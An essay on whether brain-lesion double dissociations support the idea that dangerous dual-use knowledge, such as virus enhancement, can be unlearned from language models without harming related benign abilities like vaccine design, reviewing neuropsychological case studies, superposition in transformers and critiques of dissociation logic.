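# Do double dissociations in the brain show that dangerous capabilities can be removed from a language model without harming benign ones?

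## The argument from brain damage to unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers first wanted it to protect privacy, by deleting the influence of one person's records without retraining the model from scratch. More recently, they have pursued it as a safety measure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from so much text that they acquire some knowledge their developers don't want them to share.

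Developers may want a language model with a good knowledge of virology to continue helping laboratories design vaccines, but to be useless to anyone trying to make a virus spread more easily. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives this pair as an example of dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Both tasks require much the same biology. The problem recurs in computer security, where checking a patch requires understanding the flaw that an attacker would exploit, and in nuclear engineering, where reactor models and weapons physics share a theoretical basis.

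Brain damage sometimes takes away one mental ability and leaves a closely related one intact, which suggests that the brain keeps the two at least partly separate. If artificial networks do the same, targeted damage to a language model might remove a dangerous ability without harming a useful one.

### Dissociations and modules

A lesion is damage to part of a brain or the deliberate disabling of part of an artificial network. When a lesion impairs task A and spares task B, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. A double dissociation adds a second case, in which a different lesion impairs B and spares A. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, but nineteenth-century physicians had already described the classic example, in which some patients understood speech but could barely produce it and others spoke fluently but understood little.

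The psychologist A. J. Parkin explained the difference between single and double dissociations with television sets. A set can lose its colour and keep its picture, but not the reverse, so this is a single dissociation. Sound and picture show a double dissociation, because a set can lose either one and keep the other. Someone who had never opened a television could infer from two broken ones, one with only a picture and one with only sound, that sound and picture have separate circuits.

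Psychologists and philosophers usually call such separable parts modules, though they use the word with varying strictness. The strict sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system qualifies if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree, and one of them, informational encapsulation, is close to essential. An encapsulated system uses only its input and its own stored information, not what the rest of the mind knows. In the standard example, a visual illusion makes two lines of equal length look unequal even after the viewer has measured them.

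Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that general reasoning was not. He argued that deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows, and that a belief's plausibility depends on how it fits with all the others, so no encapsulated system could do it. Later theorists, especially Peter Carruthers, extended modules to reasoning, but only by giving up encapsulation and most of the other marks of a module. They kept dissociability, the property that damage can disable one system with little effect on others. Expertise in virology is learned knowledge used in reasoning, so Fodor's theory, the best-known case for a modular mind, gives no reason to expect such expertise to have its own module.

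The strict module's physical requirements also don't fit the brain well. Strong localisation, in the encyclopedia's terms, means that a system occupies a limited amount of circuitry and that this circuitry does nothing else. Yet a brain region once thought to serve only face recognition also responds to cars and birds, and imaging studies generally point to overlapping, distributed networks. Partial modularity, a weaker idea, fits this evidence better. It means that some parts matter much more for one function than for others, while other parts are shared. The argument from brain damage to unlearning requires only partial modularity, but an intervention aimed at one ability can still harm another by affecting the parts they share.

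### How a language model holds what it learns

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. It does this using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the strengths of the network's connections. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the predictions, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for each input. What the model has learned about viruses is stored in its weights and affects the activations when the model receives a question about viruses.

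Most language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers, a vector, that represents the token. In the smallest of the OPT models from Meta, which figured in early searches for modules, this vector has 768 entries, and each of the 12 blocks contains 3,072 feed-forward neurons. A neuron of this kind does a small calculation:

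*a* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the incoming vector, *w* holds the neuron's input weights, *b* is a constant, and σ replaces negative results with zero. The neuron then adds *a* times its output weights to the running vector. It therefore responds to one pattern in the input and adds one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by the strength of its response. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) builds on earlier work that treats feed-forward neurons as memories, with the input weights as the key and the output weights as the stored content.

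Ablation means zeroing or replacing the activity of chosen parts of a network. An experimenter could easily use it to remove knowledge of how to enhance viruses if that knowledge had its own neurons, but a network represents many more features than it has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. The network gives each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere only slightly.

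Ablating a single neuron can affect several features at once. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features as the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Zeroing the first neuron erases the first feature, removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two, and leaves those two pointing in opposite directions. Zeroing the second neuron also affects more than one feature. A more precise tool acts on a subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity, each of which may involve many neurons. Two abilities might therefore be separable as subspaces even if they share most of their neurons.

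Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, distinguish localisation from entanglement. Localisation concerns where in the parameters some knowledge resides. Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations, processing pathways or parameters. Dual-use knowledge is likely to be heavily entangled, and Ronchetti gives reasons for this besides superposition. Harmful and harmless requests in the same science use the same technical vocabulary, and a transformer processes them in much the same way in its early and middle layers, so they diverge mostly in the later layers.

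### What unlearning has to achieve

Unlearning, in its older, privacy-related sense, means removing the influence of particular training examples. Pochinkov and Schoots use the word for removing an ability, such as writing code or producing toxic text. Safety work needs this second sense because a model could learn how to enhance a virus by combining many individually harmless documents, so there would be no short list of documents to delete.

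Experimenters define an unlearning task with sets of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Collateral damage is loss of ability on material the model was meant to keep. Many experiments add an adjacent set, on subjects close to the forget set, because damage is most likely there. Wybitul and colleagues, for instance, used Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set, articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science as the adjacent set, and everything else as the retain set. They used the adjacent articles only for measurement, not for training during unlearning.

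The choice of test material matters a great deal in the virology case, because vaccine design is about as close to the forget set as a subject can be. A method could leave the model's knowledge of history and geography intact, score well on a broad retain set, and still ruin vaccine design, the one benign ability at issue.

Removal can also be too shallow. A model may stop giving dangerous answers but keep most of the mechanisms that produced them, and a little further training may then restore the ability. This is called relearning. The October 2023 post *Machine unlearning evaluations as interpretability* lists the time a model needs to relearn a skill as one possible measure of how thoroughly a technique has removed it.

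### From modules to separable abilities

The idea that a neural network might have separable parts for different abilities has a short history in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan and colleagues borrowed terms from neurology. They divided trained networks into clusters of neurons and "lesioned" them by setting the neurons' activations to zero. To test whether part of a cluster was especially important, they compared the drop in accuracy from lesioning it with the drop from lesioning the same number of random neurons in the same layer.

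A second project, also motivated by biology, began at the AI Safety Camp in 2022 under the mentorship of the alignment researcher John Wentworth and appeared as the series *Selection Theorems*. The team observed that living things have separate hearts and livers rather than one organ that does both jobs. If trained networks also divided into modules, and a system's goals had their own module, people might be able to inspect and change those goals. The team therefore wanted to know what makes modules arise. In a well-known 2005 experiment, Kashtan and Alon had reported that small networks evolve modules when their task keeps switching between goals with common sub-tasks. The team's first attempt to reproduce this with neural networks mostly failed, because the networks became tangled whether or not the goal switched.

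In the 2022 post *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, Nicholas Pochinkov drew a comparison with neuroscience and suggested that different sections of a language model might be responsible for "thinking" about different things. Pochinkov proposed a test for this, which was to remove everything from a model except its ability to write code, then give it a passage of Shakespeare and see whether it continues with code. Pochinkov conceded that a model could also pass if someone altered only its final output step and left all its processing of Shakespeare in place. The post compared the activations that news articles, research papers and program code produced in two OPT models, and found no strong evidence for or against modules.

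Pochinkov then narrowed the question from modularity in general to separability, the extent to which different parts of a model are responsible for different tasks. Pochinkov also reversed the test, now aiming to delete coding and keep the model's other skills. This became the pruning method of Pochinkov and Schoots, who present it as a possible precaution against both misuse and misaligned goals. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill with plenty of data and little risk in the laboratory, and they expected the method to extend to harmful skills such as manipulation.

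Neuroscientists and language researchers have also compared the organisation of language models with that of the brain. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) conclude that language models develop a modular organisation that mirrors the human brain's. This is the strongest claim of its kind. They suggest using it to make predictions about brain imaging, study how one mental system passes information to another, and design future models, but they do not suggest using it to remove dangerous abilities. That omission is less surprising given that, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes, the people who study brain lesions and the people who disable parts of language models have worked largely independently.

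### The argument in five premises

None of these works states the whole argument from double dissociation to unlearning. Pochinkov argues from modules to removal and uses the brain as an analogy. Han and colleagues argue from the brain to language models but don't extend the argument to removal. The reconstruction below joins these steps.

1. Brain functions doubly dissociate. Case studies of patients test this, and the closer the two abilities are to each other, the more the cases bear on dual-use knowledge.

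2. A double dissociation shows that two functions have separable machinery. This is a claim about inference, so more patients cannot settle it. The useful evidence comes from artificial systems whose structure the experimenter already knows: if lesions in a system without separate parts can produce the same pattern, the inference is unsafe.

3. Language models have a similar organisation. Ablation experiments test this directly. Resemblance between a model's activations and recordings of brain activity does not, because, as *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) points out, similar representations leave open whether the stages of processing can be separated. Architecture alone does not settle the matter either. According to the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), all modern networks are modular to some extent, yet even a moderate number of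 connections between modules entangles their functions.

4. The line between dangerous and benign knowledge falls where the machinery separates. Grammar and arithmetic are different kinds of task. Designing a vaccine and enhancing a virus may be the same kind of task with different purposes, and nothing obliges a network to divide its knowledge according to what people might do with it. Unlearning experiments test this premise when they measure damage on adjacent subjects.

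5. An intervention can find the separable part, and the ability then stays gone. Testing this takes attempts to recover the ability, through further training or through cleverly written prompts, after an unlearning method appears to have worked.

Only the first three premises concern the brain, and they offer a reason for optimism about unlearning. Even if brain damage had never produced a double dissociation, engineers might still find a removable subspace for virus enhancement, or train a model from the start so that such knowledge collects in one place. And even if the brain were as modular as anyone has claimed, vaccine design and virus enhancement could still rely on the same part of the model.

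## What patients with brain damage show

Physicians and psychologists have collected cases of dissociation for more than 150 years, so plenty of evidence supports the argument's first premise. It is harder to say how similar two abilities can be and still be impaired separately, and how much else the patient loses.

### Speaking, understanding and reading

The classic division between producing speech and understanding it goes back to two physicians. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient named Leborgne, who could say little except the syllable "tan" and had damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but had trouble understanding speech, and whose damage was further back, in the temporal lobe. Both conditions are forms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and are still named after the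 two physicians.

These cases separate speaking from understanding less neatly than the usual summary suggests. Wernicke himself thought posterior damage impaired both. *Grammatical parallelism in aphasia revisited* (2021) tested a version of this idea for grammar in 53 patients with left-hemisphere strokes. Patients with paragrammatic speech, which is fluent but wrongly constructed, reliably had trouble understanding grammar too. Patients with agrammatic speech, which is halting and lacks many grammatical words, did not. Broca's aphasia can therefore spare comprehension, but Wernicke's aphasia spares only fluency, not the ability to produce correct sentences.

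Reading disorders provide a cleaner double dissociation. English readers have to work out an invented word such as "slint" from its letters, but they can pronounce an irregular word such as "yacht" only if they already know it. People with surface dyslexia can still sound out invented words but often misread irregular ones. K.T., a patient whom Rosaleen McCarthy and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1986, read invented words accurately and got most irregular words wrong. People with phonological dyslexia show the reverse pattern. Elaine Funnell reported in 1983 that her patient W.B. could read most familiar words but no invented ones. The traditional explanation is that the brain has two routes from print to sound, one using letter-sound rules and the other using stored words, though researchers later used computer models to challenge this explanation.

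Another pair of patients differed in whether they read abstract or concrete words better. C.A.V., whom Warrington described in 1981, read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones. P.W., in a 1977 report by Karalyn Patterson and Anthony Marcel, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Neither patient kept either ability intact. C.A.V. misread almost half of the abstract words, which were supposedly the easier kind. An unlearning method that cut a model's score on virus enhancement to 36% and its score on vaccine design to 55% would not be considered a success, because it would also have harmed a benign capability.

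### Arithmetic and logic after severe aphasia

The dissociation between language and calculation is more pronounced. The language network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond to speech and writing but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* cites a series of lesion studies in which damage to this network impaired language but not other kinds of thinking.

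*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) examined S.A., S.O. and P.R., three men with severe aphasia and extensive left-hemisphere damage. In one test, the men heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. None of them did better than chance. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and 60 ÷ 12 from 12 ÷ 60, where order matters in much the same way. They also understood brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. In 64 bracketed problems, S.A. made this kind of mistake four times, S.O. once and P.R. twice.

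| Task | Maximum score | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (chance = 50) | 100 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (chance = 50) | 100 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division | 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in either order | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order | 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
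| Bracketed expressions | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men's arithmetic was not perfect. S.O., a former university professor with advanced competence in mathematics, got only 11 of 20 whole-number divisions right. Varley and colleagues describe his difficulty as limited and say it mainly involved two-digit multipliers and divisors. But without scores from before his illness, nobody can tell how much of his ability he had lost.

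Varley and colleagues also leave open what the damage had separated. Grammar and arithmetic may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they may share one that these patients could still use for numbers but not for words. The difference matters for unlearning because a shared mechanism would still be working even though the patients had lost an ability that used it.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this research from arithmetic to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. They designed logic games without words for two people whose strokes had severely impaired their ability to understand and produce language, according to MIT's *Separating logic and language*. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* reports that the two patients solved 76% and 98% of the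 problems that required them to find a rule, about as well as healthy controls. They also scored well above the average for their age on puzzles with geometric patterns. The study's preprint adds that logical reasoning did not engage the language network.

Other researchers read the evidence on aphasia differently. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. They also argue that two functions with separate circuitry can still depend on each other, since language might help to build an ability that later works without it. Varley and colleagues accept that possibility for arithmetic. The successful patients show that an adult can calculate and reason with very little language. But there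 are only five of them in these two studies, and they can't show that aphasia usually leaves reasoning intact.

### Damage to general reasoning

If language can fail while reasoning survives, reasoning presumably depends on something else. The leading candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Researchers associate it with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is little help.

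Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested this in 80 patients. They used brain scans of healthy volunteers to make two maps, one showing the probability that each point in the brain belongs to the multiple-demand network and the other showing the same for the language network. They measured the damage to each network by adding up that map's probabilities within the patient's lesion. They estimated each patient's loss of fluid intelligence by comparing the patient's scores on two puzzle tests with those expected for someone of the same age and IQ before the damage.

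Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference (0.04). Verbal fluency, measured by how many words beginning with a given letter a patient could produce in a minute, was lower in patients with more damage to the language network (−0.28), but not in those with more damage to the multiple-demand network. Because this double dissociation appears across a whole group, it is less vulnerable to the oddities of one or two people.

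The correlation of 0.3 is also fairly weak, accounting for only about 9% of the differences between patients. Verbal fluency and fluid intelligence were correlated at 0.41, so before looking for the effect of the lesions, Woolgar and colleagues subtracted the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence predicted. They also excluded people with overt aphasia, so their result provides little evidence about the kind of patient that Varley studied.

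A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), did not find the same link. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues gave 227 patients and 165 healthy people a 12-item test in which they had to complete patterns of geometric figures. Healthy people averaged 8.7 correct answers, patients with left frontal damage 7.7 and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Patients with damage elsewhere did about as well as the healthy group. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the scores.

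The disagreement may come partly from how the two teams measured damage. Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much of the network a lesion had destroyed. Cipolotti and colleagues calculated what share of the lesion lay inside the network, so a tiny lesion entirely inside it would count as greater damage than a huge one half outside it. Cipolotti's team also had only 23 scanned patients with no damage to the network, compared with 153 with some. When they examined the network's parts separately, one region on the right did predict lower scores.

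*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) looked at general ability more broadly, using 23 common tests and 473 patients. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Sozer and colleagues mapped the damage associated with poor language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability, and found that the maps overlapped. When they removed the contribution of *g* from each ability, the maps overlapped significantly less, and distinct locations appeared for some abilities that had none before. In their map of *g* itself, the associated regions were on the left, towards the back of the brain, which fits neither of the other two studies.

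So researchers do not agree on where general reasoning is located, but all three teams found brain damage that impaired it, and Sozer and colleagues found that it contributes to performance on nearly every task. Enhancing a virus would take planning and troubleshooting as well as knowledge of virology, so unlearning could stop a model from doing it by making the model worse at reasoning. Anyone who tested only the dangerous task would mistake this for successful removal.

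### Selection, chance and group averages

Bell and Bultitude (2017) point out in *Methods matter* that strokes follow the brain's blood vessels, so they affect some regions often and others rarely, and the damage almost never stops at the border of a functional area. All three of Varley's patients had damage in the territory of the same artery, the left middle cerebral. Two unrelated functions may fail together just because one artery supplies both, so losing both is poor evidence that they share a mechanism. Patients who lose one function and keep the other are rare, and they are poor evidence about the typical patient.

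Researchers often see patients months or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganised or the patient may have learned to compensate, so an ability that looks spared may have been lost and partly rebuilt.

Some patients become famous because their lesions are unusual. Bell and Bultitude give the example of D.F., whose visual problems followed carbon monoxide poisoning. In *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, Goldberg (1995) argues that strong dissociations are rare, and that researchers seldom report how many ordinary patients they passed over to find one. Weak dissociations, in which one ability suffers somewhat more than another, are much more common but get little attention because they seem uninformative. Goldberg thinks they are the better guide, and that they suggest functions in the cortex have no sharp boundaries between them.

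Goldberg also gives a personal example of how a dissociation can arise without a lesion. Goldberg is a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired, Goldberg loses English words for household utensils but keeps abstract English words. In Russian, Goldberg loses abstract words, such as scientific terms, first. After a stroke, a neuropsychologist who tested only one language might report a selective loss of concrete or abstract words, much like the one in C.A.V. or P.W., when the real cause was an uneven education. General damage affects weak skills most, so a patient who was never good at something may appear to have lost it selectively.

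Temporary strain can have a similar effect. When Blackwell and Bates (1995) gave healthy adults a second task during a grammar test, the adults showed the same selective weakness with grammatical word endings and small grammatical words as people with agrammatic aphasia.

Chance is a further problem, and its size depends on how closely two abilities are related. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, examined pairs of tests in two large groups of neurological patients. The correlations within the pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. When scores are in standard deviations and the correlation is *r*, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of

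√(2(1 − *r*))

The standard deviation of the difference between two standardized test scores is about 1.26 when the tests correlate at 0.21 and 0.57 when they correlate at 0.84. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 1.5 between them will appear in nearly a quarter of patients at the lower correlation and in fewer than one in a hundred at the higher one. A researcher who ignores the correlation will overestimate the importance of gaps between unrelated abilities and miss real dissociations between similar ones. Dissociations between similar abilities would tell us the most about whether vaccine design can be separated from virus enhancement.

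Testing many abilities makes chance findings almost certain. In *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015) gave a long set of language and number tasks to 60 people with aphasia. For the 19 subtests with data from healthy people, they estimated that 97% of the normal population would have at least one abnormally large difference between two scores. The patients had far more of these differences than chance would produce, so many of their dissociations were probably real, but a single dissociation in one patient would have been very weak evidence.

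The same study also shows that a group average can differ from the results of individual patients. German uses the article *die* for both plural nouns and feminine singular ones. As a group, the patients were better at choosing it for plurals, but only nine patients showed a dissociation in that direction, while 29 showed the opposite one. Rath and colleagues suspect that these 29 had trouble suppressing the more familiar singular article. The group average hid this subgroup, and a single case study could also have missed it by examining one of the nine.

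Rath and colleagues also give a better idea of how common Varley's pattern is. On some tasks, patients did better with numbers than with language. For example, 29 were better at naming the next number in a sequence than the next letter, and none showed the reverse. But 26 were worse at recalling arithmetic facts than facts about the meanings of words, and only six were better. This shows that aphasia often damages some part of arithmetic. It doesn't directly contradict Varley and colleagues, because their patients could work an answer out, while recalling a memorised multiplication table may rely more on words.

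Other recent evidence is also mixed. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, four participants performed well on most number tasks, two with Broca's aphasia had severe difficulties, and others did well on one task but had problems with another. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia. Calculation was their most impaired number skill, and the difference from healthy people remained after the researchers controlled for language ability.

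The location of surgical damage depends less on blood supply because surgeons choose what to cut, although tumours also favour certain places. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) analysed 252 patients who had operations for slow-growing brain tumours. It linked language, spatial and executive functions to different combinations of damage in the cortex and in the fibres that connect its regions. These relationships formed a continuum rather than matching each function to a single region. This is close to partial modularity, and it means even a well-placed cut may affect several abilities to different degrees.

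### Where the dividing lines fall

Brain damage can impair one ability while sparing a closely related one. Within arithmetic, *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* lists double dissociations between remembering facts, carrying out procedures and understanding concepts. One patient with Broca's aphasia was very poor at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at working them out from other facts. Another patient, with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings, had lost many arithmetic facts but could still play numerical Sudoku very well.

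Even these fine divisions separate different operations or different kinds of material. Remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 uses a different process from working it out, as does sounding out a nonword from recognising "yacht". Vaccine design and virus enhancement do not clearly differ in either way. If Goldberg is right that similar functions occupy neighbouring cortex, with no sharp borders, abilities this closely related should be the hardest for damage to separate.

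A patient who had lost the harmful use of some knowledge but kept the harmless use would strongly support the argument. For example, a locksmith might have a stroke and still be able to fit and repair locks but not pick them, while a second locksmith had the opposite problem. None of the patients described above fits this pattern. That isn't conclusive, because neuropsychologists have had little reason to test for this kind of deficit and standard tests would not reveal it. But the dissociations they have found give no sign that the brain organizes knowledge by how a person might use it.

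The closest parallel may be damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described E.V.R., an accountant who had surgery there for a tumour when he was in his thirties. His intelligence scores stayed high, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, divorced twice and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported that E.V.R. performed normally when asked to think of ways to handle social situations, predict the consequences and reason about moral dilemmas, although he did not act on this knowledge in his own life.

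This is a dissociation between knowledge and conduct, and it resembles a change of disposition more than a loss of capability. The closest equivalent in a language model would be training it to refuse questions about enhancing viruses. Unlike E.V.R., whose conduct got worse, the model would behave better, but it would still have the knowledge, and someone who got past the refusal could use it.

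## What a double dissociation proves and what removal requires

When Teuber introduced the term double dissociation, he said that conclusive proof of separate functions would require this pattern. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the pattern does not logically entail separate functions, and theorists have since described several ways a system without separate modules could produce it. These objections weaken the argument's second premise, that a double dissociation reveals separable machinery. They matter less for unlearning, because an ability can be disabled even if it doesn't have its own module.

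### The difficulty explanation

A single dissociation may show only that one task is harder than another. Teuber drew on Karl Lashley's studies of rats with brain damage. Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50% had no effect on its performance in a simpler maze. A rat that had lost 30% would do badly in the complex maze and well in the simpler one, although neither maze depended on a particular region of the cortex.

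In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, the psychologist Tim Shallice (1991) lists differences of this kind among the artefacts that can mislead researchers who study single patients. He thinks of each system as having a resource that damage reduces, and assumes that losing some of it never improves performance. A patient might read common words but not rare ones because rare words are more demanding, so this difference would not show that the brain has separate systems for the two.

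A second patient with the opposite pattern seems to exclude this explanation, but Shallice found an exception, which the philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, sets out in detail. Suppose that a single system performs two tasks. Performance on task A holds up well under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. Two patients might then have these scores:

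| Patient | Resource left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate damage | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Severe damage | 20% | 5% | 20% |

Two patients with damage to the same system can show opposite patterns, one doing better on task A than on task B and the other doing better on B than on A. These patterns don't show that the tasks rely on separate systems if the moderately damaged patient beats the severely damaged one on both tasks. Shallice therefore proposed a stricter test, in which each patient must outperform the other on one of the tasks. A single resource cannot produce this crossover, because the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks.

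The patients C.A.V. and P.W. appear to pass the stricter test. C.A.V. read more of the abstract words than P.W., and P.W. read more of the concrete ones. If the two reports used equally hard words, difficulty can't explain this crossover. Davies notes that the crossover matters more than whether a patient's better score is in the normal range.

### Crossovers from a single process

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that even a double dissociation can come from one process. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, give a formal version of their framework. If a single process has efficiency *p*, the scores on two tasks are

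*t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*)

If both functions rise with *p*, the two scores rise and fall together, so a crossover is impossible. But if *g*₁ rises and *g*₂ falls, any two people with different values of *p* will show a crossover. For example, someone who reads well finds it hard to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, while someone who can't read has no such trouble. Damage to reading alone would therefore lower a person's score on a reading test and might raise their score on the ink test.

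Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which both scores change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. A single process can't produce both patterns if each score only rises or only falls as the process strengthens. Kadlec and van Rooij add that even a reversed association doesn't show that two processes can vary independently. In their counterexample, the level of one process completely determines the level of the other, which weakens as the first strengthens. A task that uses both has the score *p* − *p*², where *p* is the level of one process, so the score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls.

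Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, consider Dunn and Kirsner's objection narrower than critics of double dissociations suggest, because it applies when researchers don't know whether better processing raises or lowers the score. In their view, an acceptable measure can sometimes fail to register a change, but it must never systematically move in the wrong direction. They argue that if both measures meet that standard, a double dissociation refutes every single-process explanation.

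Most tests of knowledge probably meet the standard, but a test of hazardous knowledge might not. A more capable model could recognise and refuse more of the dangerous questions, so its score would fall as its ability rose. Researchers would have to bypass the refusals before treating the score as a measure of capability.

State-trace analysis extends the same reasoning by plotting scores on one task against scores on another across many conditions. If all the points lie on one rising curve, changes in a single quantity can explain them. Many published dissociations look weaker under this method. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) reported in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* that most of the evidence for two systems of category learning disappeared, as did much of the support for dual processes in reasoning.

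Yet the method can only be used to count the quantities that vary, not the systems behind them. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, show this with a standard model of how people sort objects into categories. The model has only one system, but when they varied two of its settings, how well a person tells objects apart and how the person divides attention, the points scattered across the whole plot. They also prove that the method can test for double dissociations but not single ones, which limits its use for unlearning.

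### Shared parts and separate failures

The psychologist Nick Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, accepts that a double dissociation reveals some difference between two tasks but argues that the difference may be tiny. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer that people have two digestive systems, but there is only one, and the difference lies in a few chemical details.

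For example, suppose that tasks A and B share 95 parts, that each has 5 more of its own, and that a task fails completely if it loses any part it needs. Destroying A's 5 parts makes A fail completely and leaves B untouched, and destroying B's 5 does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the tasks share 95% of the parts that each one needs.

Accidental damage would rarely produce this result. Losing one of the system's 105 parts at random affects both tasks about 90% of the time. A lesion that destroyed three random parts would abolish A and spare B only about once in 19,000 cases. Real lesions destroy neighbouring tissue, so the odds are different in a brain, but the example shows how dissociations in a few rare patients could be genuine and still give a misleading picture of how much two abilities share. An engineer working on a language model can choose which parts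 to disable, so the rarity of such damage is less of a problem than finding the right five parts.

Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if neither has parts of its own. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour imagines two modules that both help to recognise rectangles and ovals. The first processes rectangles more easily, and the second processes ovals more easily. Mild damage to the first module makes ovals unrecognisable but spares rectangles, and mild damage to the second does the opposite. This double dissociation shows that there are at least two modules, but not that either task can be done without one of them.

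Partial damage also undermines inferences from more detailed patterns. Suppose that one central module connects two inputs, heard and written words, to two outputs, speaking and writing. If damage always destroyed a component completely, no patient could lose only one of the four resulting abilities, such as writing down a heard word. Finding such a patient would therefore refute this model. But if writing down heard words demands the most from the central module, mild damage there could cause exactly this loss. Glymour concludes that inferences about modules depend almost entirely on knowing how demanding each ability is.

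Shallice gives an example of a double dissociation without modules. A patient with a small blind spot may see well 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15 degrees, while another patient has the reverse problem. Both locations belong to one continuous map, and the two patients have damage in different places on it. A language model's features could be arranged similarly, with related topics close together and no boundary between them.

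Davies doesn't dispute these possibilities but denies that they ruin neuropsychology. In Davies's view, a double dissociation, like other scientific evidence, doesn't prove a theory. Researchers infer the best available explanation, so a double dissociation only has to make one theory more plausible than its rivals.

Two memory patients show what a double dissociation can prove. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat short lists of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. His case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. K.F., who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new word pairs normally. When Warrington first suggested that such a patient existed, Shallice replied that it was theoretically impossible. K.F.'s case made it much more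 plausible that information can reach long-term memory by another route, but it did not prove that the two kinds of memory share nothing.

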